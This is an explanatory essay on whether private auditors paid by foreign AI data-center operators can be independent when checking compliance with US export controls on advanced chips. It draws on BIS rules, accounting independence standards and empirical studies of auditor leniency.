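# Auditor independence when data-center operators pay for their own security audits

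## What a data-center export audit checks, and who pays for it

An export-compliance audit checks whether the operator of a data center abroad meets the conditions on which the United States allowed it to have advanced AI chips. Those conditions concern security and who may use the machines. US officials cannot be at every site, so private firms may do some of the checking, and the operator is the obvious one to pay them. That gives the auditor a reason to go easy on the operator, an old problem of auditor independence that also arises with company accounts and bond ratings. How serious the problem is for AI chips depends a good deal on what the audit has to find out and who currently has a duty to find it out.

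### Why the chips need a license

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports, gave its reasons in a 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. BIS wrote that foreign adversaries want the chips to build AI models for military planning, logistics, surveillance and signals intelligence, and that advanced models could also make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. China is the main concern. The rules require a license to ship the chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), even if the company takes delivery somewhere else.

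Computing power can still reach such a company in two ways. One is diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a place or user the license does not allow. Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm that oversees one of the licensed data centers, cites these figures in its white paper *Verifying the Stack* (2026) but grants that the public evidence on smuggling is incomplete and partly anecdotal.

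The other way is remote access, in which the company rents time on chips in a third country and uses them over a network. This was legal for years. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

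BIS has no general authority over a Saudi university or an Emirati technology company, but it can regulate what they do with the chips. US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States, so a later sale to another country (a "reexport") or a transfer to someone else in the same country can need a license too, and whoever has the chip at the time is responsible for complying. The operator also accepts conditions in exchange for approval. Under the validated end user program, the US government approves foreign recipients in advance so that shipments to them need no individual license. The approval letter lists the permitted items and the conditions. Whatever the operator told BIS in its application counts as a continuing statement of fact, and the operator must promptly report any material change. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the approval. For an operator with no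 assets in the United States, losing the next shipment is probably the most effective sanction, since AI chips become outdated quickly.

### What the audit has to establish

BIS describes what such an audit covers in several places, including application forms, reporting duties and license conditions. Alvarez & Marsal group much the same content under six headings. Together, these give a fairly clear picture of an auditor's job.

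The auditor first checks how many chips there are and whether they are where they should be. A data center in the validated end user program must give BIS an inventory of the controlled items it has received, with the dates and the names of those who received them. Alvarez & Marsal want the inventory to include serial numbers and a documented chain of custody from purchase to disposal. In an indictment that a New York court unsealed in March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people associated with a large server manufacturer had sent billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asian middlemen, who had them repackaged for buyers in China. The scheme allegedly ran undetected for a long time. Records alone are not enough to catch such schemes, so someone has to match serial numbers to the machines in the racks and return to check again, because servers can be moved between visits.

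The audit also covers site security. Applicants to the program must describe their physical barriers, round-the-clock monitoring, network design, logging and cybersecurity plan, with the plan described by reference to the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An auditor can test most of this directly, by trying doors and reading logs. Besides hardware, thieves may want an AI model's trained weights, the numbers that make it work, which can be stolen over a network.

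The audit next checks how the operator vets its staff. BIS may forbid access to anyone working for a country of concern or for a party on its Entity List, the list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. Alvarez & Marsal add background screening, need-to-know limits and behavior monitoring. An auditor can confirm that the operator screened its people, but it is much harder to know whether the screening would catch a well-prepared agent.

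Export controls depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a firm with an office in Singapore and a parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. The auditor therefore has to trace who owns the operator and its larger customers, both directly and through intermediaries. Shareholdings change, so the findings can become outdated between visits.

The hardest part is finding out who uses the chips remotely, and for what. Operators in the program must send BIS a list of current customers with a description of what each one does with the computing power, but that is the operator's own account. An auditor can test it by inspecting customers' inputs and outputs, which conflicts with custom
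confidentiality and data-protection law, or by relying on telemetry, measurements that characterize a job without exposing its content. Alvarez & Marsal have every reason to present the problem as manageable, yet they call it only partly solved. They also point to "vicarious use", where an approved customer sells services to others whom neither the operator nor the auditor can easily see.

Some of these tasks leave an auditor more room for leniency than others. A count of serial numbers is either right or wrong, and a second team can repeat it. But an auditor has to use judgment to decide whether a customer with opaque shareholders is under Chinese control, or whether a burst of computing looks like the approved weather model. An auditor who doesn't want to report a problem in these areas can usually justify not reporting one. If payment by the operator distorts these audits, the distortion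 should show up mostly in the findings on ownership and remote use.

### Who gains from a clean report

The operator's benefit is the most obvious, since a clean report helps it keep its approval and get the next generation of chips. Alvarez & Marsal argue that lenders and investors also give better terms to operators that can show they comply. The auditor gets a fee and, if the client is satisfied, the next contract.

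The company that sells the chips benefits from a clean audit because it wants to keep selling them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke in March 2026 of $1 trillion in future chip sales. A clean audit also helps the seller if prosecutors investigate, because much of its liability depends on what it knew about the buyer. But a false report hurts the seller if the truth comes out. In February 2026, BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegal exports. A careful seller might therefore prefer a strict auditor, at least for customers it has doubts about.

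The host state, the country where the data center stands, has vouched for the operator. Before BIS admits a data center to the validated end user program, the reviewing agencies consider whether the host government has given the US government assurances about safe and secure use. Gulf governments are tied even more closely to operators because they have made AI a national project, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is the national champion. A bad audit report on such an operator creates diplomatic problems as well as commercial ones.

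The remaining party, BIS, should want to hear about violations, because its job is to stop diversion and it cannot act on violations it doesn't know about. But BIS also issued the license, and a violation at a prominent site would reflect on that decision. The Commerce Department is sensitive to such criticism. When it was finishing its rule on remote access, The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule could help the department push back on criticism. Every party involved in the audit therefore has some reason to welcome a clean report, though only BIS has a clear duty to distrust one.

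### Who checks whom under the US rules

BIS opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. Operators apply to a committee of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. An approved operator reports to BIS by January 15 and July 15 each year on its inventory, its use of computing power and its customers. BIS's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, also requires the operator to open its records to BIS on request, including at the site. When reviewing an application, the committee considers whether the operator has agreed to on-site reviews by US government representatives. The regulation calls for records to be reviewed "on a periodic basis" but sets no minimum number of visits.

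The program does not require operators to hire a private auditor either. The explanation that BIS published with the October 2024 rule lists "third-party monitoring" among examples of security measures an applicant might describe. An operator could therefore offer it, and BIS could make it a condition, but the program as written relies on the operator's own reports and possible government visits, so no one pays a private auditor.

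In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and revised the data-center program. The regulations as they stood in August 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, called for validated end users to have a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them, and to have no ties to foreign military and intelligence users. None of this had much practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS never enforced it, so no operator was inspected under the rule. A replacement went to the White House for review in early 2026, but the administration withdrew it in March, reportedly because agencies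 disagreed about its scope, the treatment of allies and enforcement.

Meanwhile, the chips were exported under individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The department did not publish the requirements with the statement or name an auditor. Outsiders can therefore tell that BIS is supposed to monitor two of the largest licensed purchases in the Gulf, but not how often anyone visits or what they check.

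The newest rule, on remote access, took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so the public can still comment while it applies. BIS issued it, but by the bureau's own account in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. A company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

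*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. "Linked" data centers, which share work as a single whole, are counted together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's jobs between connected buildings.

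At a site with 35,000 GB300s, as in the Gulf approvals, a Chinese customer could cross the threshold using less than 3 percent of the machines, which are much faster than H100s. An auditor would not detect this by confirming that every chip was in the building.

The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a license if the data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, whether or not the owner or operator was a party to the original sale. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to these companies when the rule came out must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The restriction does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media.

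In a separate part of the rule, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced chips need a license, citing the risk of diversion. Shipments to US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if the shipper reports them.

BIS writes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the countries of concern. The seller therefore checks the operator, and the operator checks its customers. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no outside auditor or site visit. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with consequences ranging from import restrictions to a lower standing in the export-control system. This gives host states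 a reason to care about violations, but also a reason to keep quiet about them. The 90-day deadline also depends on operators coming forward about business that the new rule restricts.

Operators know their customers better than any visitor could, and due diligence by the parties to a sale costs the government little. But the people doing these checks all make money from the transaction. Unless someone else verifies what they report, BIS has to rely on its own visits, intelligence or informants to learn of violations.

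### The third-party security consultant at KAUST

One licensed site, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, has an outside overseer. KAUST holds the AI chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer under a US export license. Alvarez & Marsal's national security practice serves there as "third-party security consultant", a firm that the Commerce Department has approved to oversee an operator's compliance with its license conditions. The university based its controls on those conditions, partly by giving new duties to a committee that had vetted research projects on its computers since 2009.

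Most of what is public about the role comes from Alvarez & Marsal's white paper. A footnote near the front discloses the firm's interest. The firm holds the KAUST position, and members of the practice, while at another firm, helped design the security environment behind G42's compliance framework, the paper's other main example. The paper also recommends making third-party oversight a permanent part of the export regime for riskier sites, which would mean more work for firms like this one. With more candor than is usual in a consultant's white paper, the firm asks readers to weigh the analysis accordingly and leaves the rules on accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability as open questions on which it claims no special authority.

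The disclosure doesn't make the evidence any stronger, though. The authors cite three facts to argue that oversight works: KAUST's machine is fast, the project met its deadlines, and G42 has produced good AI models under similar controls. These facts give some reason to think that strict conditions need not slow a data center down, but they have little bearing on whether the consultant would catch a barred user or report one. To judge that, readers would need to know how many problems the consultant has found and what happened next, which the paper doesn't report. The authors call the two sites "flagship proofs, not yet a population".

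They are clearer about what they want the role to become. They reject occasional audits as too thin and propose continuous monitoring, a duty to escalate problems, and government validation of reports. Large or sensitive sites would face all of these requirements, and smaller ones would face lighter requirements. The outside verifier would be present "from design through operations". Involving the verifier early has an advantage, because controls are cheaper to build in than to add later. But it also means that the firm checking the controls may have helped to choose them, in which case reporting a serious gap would mean reporting on its own advice.

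Who selected Alvarez & Marsal for KAUST, and who pays its fees, is not public. The Commerce Department approved the firm, but either the department or the university might have picked it. If the university did, the firm would owe its job to the university, though the government could veto the choice.

The white paper hints that the operator pays for the audit. It estimates that a large AI program starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation, at a single-digit percentage of the program's total cost of ownership, which the owner pays. It lists "third-party engagement" among the largest items in the cost of reaching verified operation. That phrase could cover lawyers and engineers as well as the security consultant, so this is not proof, but it fits the paper's general view of oversight: "The government sets the outcomes. The market provides the assurance." In such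 a market, the natural customer is the operator, who needs the consultant's report to keep its chips. The paper also says that people with the right mix of skills are scarce worldwide, so an operator may have few firms to choose from, and each firm may have few clients it can afford to lose.

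## What auditor independence means

Outsiders cannot tell whether the security consultant at KAUST is independent of the university, because the terms of its appointment are not public. Even someone with the contract would need a definition of independence to judge it against. Accountants have the most developed definition. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, is a state of mind that lets the auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised.

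The third party is a hypothetical person who needn't be an accountant but knows enough to judge the auditor's conclusions, and who weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knows or ought to know. For a data center, this could be a retired export-licensing officer who has read the audit contract and seen how much the operator pays the auditor.

Independence rules mostly deal with appearance, because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind and auditors can't reliably judge their own. Cook (1950), speaking for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, warned accountants that the most dangerous influences on their judgment are the ones they don't notice. An accountant with the highest qualifications and complete integrity could still lack independence. An auditor's honesty therefore doesn't resolve concerns about who pays for the audit. Rules based on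 appearance will sometimes exclude an auditor who would have been fair, which matters when few firms can do the work.

### What independence leaves out

Independence is different from competence. A firm with no ties to an operator may not know how to read the logs of a large computing cluster. Independence is also different from access to evidence, since an unbiased expert can't audit records that the operator withholds.

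Many companies have internal audit departments with some freedom from the teams they check, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider these insufficient on their own in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An outside firm is more independent, but how much more depends on who hired it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a scale for audits of AI agents, which are systems that act with limited supervision. Self-review gets a 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1, and a separate organization that the auditee engages and pays gets a 2. To get a 3, the top score, an auditor must be appointed and paid by a third party and have enforceable rights of access. On this scale, a consultant hired by the data-center operator would get a 2, even with no other connection to the operator.

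### Five threats

IESBA sorts the threats to independence into five categories. Payment most obviously creates a self-interest threat, which is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the auditor's judgment. For example, if an audit firm can't trace the owner of one of an operator's customers, and the operator will decide in a month whether to renew the firm's contract, the firm may have a financial reason to play down the finding. The interest may also be personal, as when a partner worries about losing a longstanding client.

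A self-review threat arises when auditors have to evaluate work that they or their firm did earlier. If the firm wrote the operator's procedure for screening customers and a barred company got through, reporting the failure means criticizing the firm's own work. The advocacy threat is that an auditor will promote the client's position so strongly that they lose objectivity. A firm that has just helped an operator persuade BIS to approve another 10,000 chips would find it awkward to report after its next visit that the site couldn't protect the chips it already had.

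Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship. An inspector who has shared a building with the security staff for four years may accept a spoken explanation for a gap in the access log, when a newcomer would want it in writing. The continuous monitoring that Alvarez & Marsal recommend probably increases this risk more than annual visits would, although it also lets the auditor see more.

Intimidation includes both real and perceived pressure, and it may be a bigger problem in data-center audits abroad than in ordinary company audits. Inspectors in the Gulf, for example, could need visas from a government that regards the operator as a national champion. If they believe an official might cancel their visas, they can feel pressured even when no one has threatened to.

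Under the code, an accountant who finds an unacceptable threat must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. The weakness is that the accountant assesses the threat, and the only check is the imaginary third party. A partner deciding whether a large fee has clouded the firm's judgment has to rely on that same judgment.

### The testing-lab rule of January 2026

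The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written its own definition of an independent checker, though for a narrower job than auditing a data center. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and made it easier to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed that it would deny such applications, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. One condition is that a third-party lab must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab confirms that the chips' capabilities match the license application, and it may do so by testing a sample it chooses.

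The lab must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have the necessary expertise. No company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. The lab may not have an ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the transaction, and it may not gain from the sale "other than by the fees they are paid" for testing.

That last clause exempts the payment that causes the concern. The exporter chooses the lab and, although the rule doesn't specify who pays, is the most likely payer. In its explanation of the rule, BIS calls the labs' assessments unbiased because labs "must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". But a lab that hopes to test the exporter's next batch does have a tie. The rule also doesn't expressly ban a fee that depends on the chips passing. The lab gives its certificate to the exporter, who submits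 it to BIS, and the rule doesn't require the lab to tell BIS directly about chips that fail.

The exemption may do little harm for this job, because a second lab can remeasure memory bandwidth and BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify. The exemption would be much riskier in a rule about audits of who controls a data center's customers.

BIS can also revoke a lab's qualification "at any time and for any reason". The lab would then lose all of this business, and that threat could well outweigh the fee from any single exporter. Exporters also have a reason to avoid doubtful labs, because if their lab's qualification is revoked, they lose access to case-by-case review until they name a new one. However, BIS can't punish anyone for a bad certificate until it learns of it. BIS is also as free to drop a lab for being too strict as for being too lenient, so in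 the accountants' terms, its power to revoke reduces a self-interest threat but adds an intimidation threat.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), which sets the independence rules for auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC, contains many specific bans but begins with a general standard. The SEC will not recognize auditors as independent if there is any issue in the engagement that they cannot judge objectively and impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think there is. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, or has the auditor check its own work, act as the client's management or staff, or serve as the client's advocate.

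BIS's rule contains only specific bans, so it permits anything they don't cover. A testing lab could, for example, do lucrative design work for the exporter on an unrelated product. The SEC also forbids contingent fees, but it allows ordinary audit fees because its ban on business relationships with clients exempts professional services. BIS's exemption for testing fees therefore follows normal auditing practice.

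Brundage and colleagues are less comfortable with that practice. They write about audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and they want auditors to have no direct financial stake in those companies, keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and earn fees that don't depend on the result. They say these safeguards are not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favorable report. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, but don't endorse any particular one.

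Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit firm should not depend on a single client for a "material" share of its revenue, meaning one that could reasonably be seen as threatening its independence. Other fields usually set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, so a firm would need at least ten clients under the lower limit or seven under the higher one. They suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

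A specialist in licensed AI data centers would have the same trouble. A large consulting firm would pass easily, but that might not be very reassuring. The operator's fee could be only 1 percent of the firm's income but most of the income of the small practice within the firm that does the audit and writes the report.

### Three hard cases

A consultant that designs an operator's controls and later certifies them would fail the SEC's independence test. Under its rule, accountants lose their independence if they design or implement a client's financial information system, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the system's results. A data center's chip inventory is a close equivalent of such a system. The SEC enforces its limits on what else auditors may sell. In 2019 it alleged that PricewaterhouseCoopers had provided prohibited services in 19 engagements for 15 listed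 companies, according to *Auditor Independence*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*.

A consultant can still give some advice. Telling an operator that its security plan falls short of the license conditions is an early audit finding, but writing a new plan is design work. Daily oversight is harder to classify. The SEC also bars auditors from performing any "ongoing monitoring function" for a client, and a security consultant who reads the logs every day may be doing that. If the operator relies on the consultant to catch intruders, the consultant is one of the security controls, and someone else needs to check whether that control works.

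Another difficult case is an auditor that the host state owns. If the state also controls the operator, the two are sister companies, and the SEC counts companies under common control with a client as the client's affiliates. If the state owns only the auditor, there is no corporate link, but the state has vouched for the operator and a bad report would embarrass it. The SEC's general standard covers that kind of mutual interest.

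BIS's testing-lab rule would exclude most state-owned auditors by requiring a US headquarters. The rule also forbids a lab to hold a stake in a party to the transaction but, oddly, doesn't mention a party that holds a stake in the lab. To exclude a lab on that ground, BIS would have to rely on the vaguer ban on benefiting from the export. A state-owned auditor may also have the legal power to demand records that a foreign firm could only request, so it could be well informed but still not credible.

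In the last of these cases, the firm charges the operator only for the audit but sells other services to the operator's investors. Under the SEC's definitions, an investor with significant influence over the client is normally an affiliate of the client too, unless the client is immaterial to the investor. A fund that owns a fifth of the operator and buys tax advice from the auditor could therefore be a problem, while a small passive shareholder usually wouldn't be. BIS's rule would not clearly apply to either, because investors are not normally parties to an export. A limit on revenue from one client should probably count fees from the operator and its investors together. If the operator provides 4 percent of the firm's fees and its main investor provides 12 percent, each is below a 15 percent limit, but a harsh report could endanger 16 percent of the firm's fees.

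### Auditors who won't report and auditors who can't find out

An auditor can be fully independent and still be unable to tell whether a barred company is using an operator's chips. Even if BIS appoints and pays an auditor with no ties to anyone involved, the operator may cite confidentiality and refuse to hand over the records showing who rents the chips. Ghanem and Al-Bander score an audit by its weakest element, so under their approach even an audit by a regulator's appointee scores zero if the only evidence is the audited company's own account.

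A definition of audit quality that Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981 separates the two problems. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2018), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote it as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In other words:

chance that a violation gets reported = chance of discovery × chance of reporting a discovered violation

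Whether an auditor finds a problem depends on competence, effort and access, while whether the auditor reports it depends mostly on independence. *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2020) similarly treats skimping on the work as a problem of audit quality and colluding with management as a problem of independence. It also regards being hired and paid by the audited company as a conflict of interest in itself.

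Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. In their model, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, without measuring, that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 percent of the faults it finds and that an auditor appointed and paid by a third party reports all of them. If either auditor has a 30 percent chance of discovering a barred customer, changing who pays raises the chance of a report from 27 to 30 percent. If the operator keeps paying but provides enough records to double the chance of discovery, the chance of a report rises to 54 percent. But if the operator's auditor would report only 30 percent of what it found, the chance starts at 9 percent. Better records then raise it to 18 percent, and a different payer raises it to 30. Which remedy matters more is therefore an empirical question about how reluctant paid auditors are to report what they find.

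It is often hard to tell from outside whether an auditor was lenient or deceived. The March 2026 indictment over the alleged diversion of AI servers concerns people associated with the US manufacturer Super Micro. US officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Neither case is about auditors, but if an auditor had given a clean report on transactions like these, BIS would not have known which of the two had happened.

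Reluctant auditors can also avoid finding out, by not asking for the customer records or by accepting the first refusal. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access. An honest auditor could then write that the operator withheld its customer records. For a site in the validated end user program, BIS could demand the records itself. If the report mentioned no refusal, BIS could ask to see the auditor's notes on the records.

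## Why an auditor may go easy on the company that pays it

Economists have a simple explanation for why a paid auditor might keep quiet about a violation. The company being audited chooses the auditor, prefers a clean report, and can replace an auditor who reports violations. The auditor wants to keep earning fees from the company, and an omitted violation seldom comes to light, so the auditor does better by saying nothing. Each step in this argument can fail, and some hold up much better than others.

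### The argument step by step

The audited company often controls the choice of auditor indirectly. At US listed companies, an audit committee of directors who must be independent chooses the auditor. In the European Union, shareholders vote on the auditor, but Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez write that at best they ratify a choice made by management or by a committee that may not be able to judge independently. An operator with one dominant owner, such as a state or a ruling family's fund, would control the choice even more directly.

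Most auditees want a clean report because a bad one costs them money. In company audits, the usual bad news is a "material weakness", a flaw in a company's financial controls that could let a significant error into its accounts. Companies that disclose one pay more to borrow and raise equity, according to research reviewed in *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019). But a company that needs outsiders to trust it has a reason to hire a strict auditor, and some companies buy audits that no law requires because their lenders want them. A data-center operator also needs BIS to believe its auditor, though once it has a violation to hide, it wants one that BIS trusts but that is lenient in practice.

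A company probably wants a strict auditor least when it buys an audit only because the rules require one. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* that these companies are smaller and have little reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and that smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors do the work. Data-center operators aren't small, but few would pay for an export-compliance audit if their access to chips didn't depend on it.

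Only about 5 percent of companies change auditors in a year, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, because changing is expensive. US listed companies must also disclose an auditor's departure and any disagreements that preceded it, so firing a stubborn auditor attracts attention. These deterrents may weaken the threat of replacement, but low turnover doesn't prove that auditors feel safe, because they may keep their clients partly by avoiding the reports that would lose them.

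Future fees are valuable because of what the auditor learns in the first year. A new auditor has to study the client's systems and check its opening figures, but doesn't have to repeat all of that work the next year. The incumbent can therefore undercut rivals and still make a profit. Competing firms know this, so they bid low for the first year, even below cost, and expect to recover the money later. Economists call the later profits quasi-rents, and the auditor loses them if the client leaves. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client. Such a fall seems more likely at a data center, where a new auditor must match thousands of serial numbers to machines and learn how the network fits together.

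Finally, omissions seldom come to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier.

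Even when a fraud comes to light, the SEC usually doesn't charge the auditor. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that it had done so in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17 percent. Many of the auditors it didn't charge may have done nothing wrong, so this figure doesn't measure lax enforcement. If a third of frauds come to light, about 6 percent of all frauds lead to charges against the auditor, but this estimate is very rough because the two figures come from different samples.

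### When silence pays

These steps combine into a condition. An auditor who cares only about money keeps quiet about a violation if:

value of future profits from the client > chance of exposure × loss on exposure

The left side is what the auditor would lose by reporting, assuming the client would then leave. The right side is the expected cost of staying silent. "Exposure" means that someone discovers both the violation and the auditor's failure to report it. The loss includes fines, damages and lost business.

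In a hypothetical example, an audit firm makes a profit of $0.5 million a year from an operator and expects to keep the contract for eight more years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the firm discounts each year's profit at 10 percent, which makes the eight years of profit worth about $2.67 million. If an omitted violation has a 5 percent chance of exposure, the loss on exposure must exceed $2.67 million ÷ 0.05, or about $53 million, for silence to be unprofitable on average. That is more than 100 times the annual profit from the contract.

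The result depends heavily on the chance of exposure:

| Chance of exposure | Loss needed to deter silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | $267 million |
| 5% | $53 million |
| 20% | $13 million |
| 50% | $5 million |

Many auditors would report a violation even if it lost them money, out of conscience or professional pride. The condition shows only the direction and strength of their financial incentive. It also assumes that reporting a violation always loses the client. If the chance were only one in ten, the expected losses would be a tenth of those in the table.

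### Whether reputation is enough

The main reply is that an auditor caught covering for one client may lose the others. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that this makes large audit firms more independent, because they have more profit from other clients to lose.

Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez express this with a version of the condition above in which an exposed auditor loses the profits from all its other clients. If every client is equally valuable, the dollar amounts cancel out. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, an auditor needs more than 20 other clients for honesty to be more profitable, and Arthur Andersen had about 2,300.

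Some evidence supports the reply. Lennox (1999), in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, found that large auditors' reports warned of financial distress more accurately than small auditors' reports, after allowing for differences between their clients. Tóth (2014), in *Reputation Effects in the Market of Certifiers*, used Andersen's collapse to test whether companies prefer dishonest auditors, as they might if they only wanted clean reports. Demand instead fell for auditors with worse signals of quality. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Mert and a co-author likewise found that clients prefer audit firms that do better in inspections by the US audit regulator.

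Andersen is an awkward case for the theory, because the risk of losing its 2,300 clients should have deterred it from going easy on any one of them. Part of the explanation is that a partner enjoys much of the benefit of keeping a big client, while the whole firm bears the damage from a scandal, as Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out. Andersen's partners lost money when the firm failed, but they were typically able to continue their careers elsewhere.

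Audit firms can also penalize their own staff for being strict. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, followed US partners who reported that a client's financial controls were inadequate. These partners were more likely to be moved to other clients, and tended to have lower fees and less prestigious work afterward. The effect was stronger when the client was important to the firm.

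A reputation for strictness may also deter clients. Cowle and Rowe compared the growth of audit offices that reported more and fewer material weaknesses. They excluded clients that left after receiving such a report, so the comparison shows how other companies responded. For each additional weakness an office reported, its client growth over the next year was 2.2 percent lower and its fee growth 6.1 percent lower. In the published version, the figures are 2.8 and 4.2 percent. In *Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?*, Ege and Stuber (2022) found that audit offices that let insurers turn losses into profits through convenient estimates tended to gain market share afterward.

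These results can be reconciled with Tóth's, because companies may avoid both auditors whom investors no longer trust and auditors who are likely to find fault with them. An auditor would then attract the most business by having a good reputation and being lenient with clients. Concern for reputation would deter auditors from widely publicized failures, but would do much less to deter doubtful judgments that nobody is likely to revisit.

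### What auditors did when they lost clients

The closest parallel to the export-compliance audits that operators buy to keep their licenses for chips is probably the Single Audit. This is a yearly check on organizations that spend large amounts of US federal money, including universities, charities and local governments. The recipient picks a private auditor by competitive bidding and pays the fee from its federal funding. The auditor checks the recipient's accounts and its compliance with federal rules, and the report goes to the government, which can withhold money if it finds serious problems.

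*Contagious Deregulation* (Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, 2024) studied what happened when the government raised the spending threshold for these audits from $500,000 to $750,000. Small recipients no longer needed an audit, and almost all stopped buying one. The rules for larger recipients stayed the same, but many of their auditors had just lost other business. If auditors' judgments didn't depend on their need for clients, the change should not have affected the larger recipients' results.

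The researchers had about 573,000 audit reports from 1997 to 2022, covering $23.6 trillion in federal money. For the main test, they used the three years before the change took effect in 2016 and the three years from 2016 on. The affected auditors had at least one client below the new threshold in 2015. The comparison group had no such clients, but had at least one spending between $1 million and $1.5 million. The researchers compared how the two groups' reports changed, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes any trend that both groups share.

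Before the change, about 7.2 percent of audits ended in a negative opinion, meaning the auditor found exceptions or serious failings. Afterward, the rate among affected auditors fell by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 41 percent. Adverse opinions, the most severe kind, fell by 84 percent. The two groups' rates had moved similarly before 2016, and the gap lasted through all three years afterward. In stricter comparisons that allowed for separate trends in each state or type of recipient, the drop in negative opinions was smaller, at 26 to 28 percent, according to conference slides by Hajda and colleagues.

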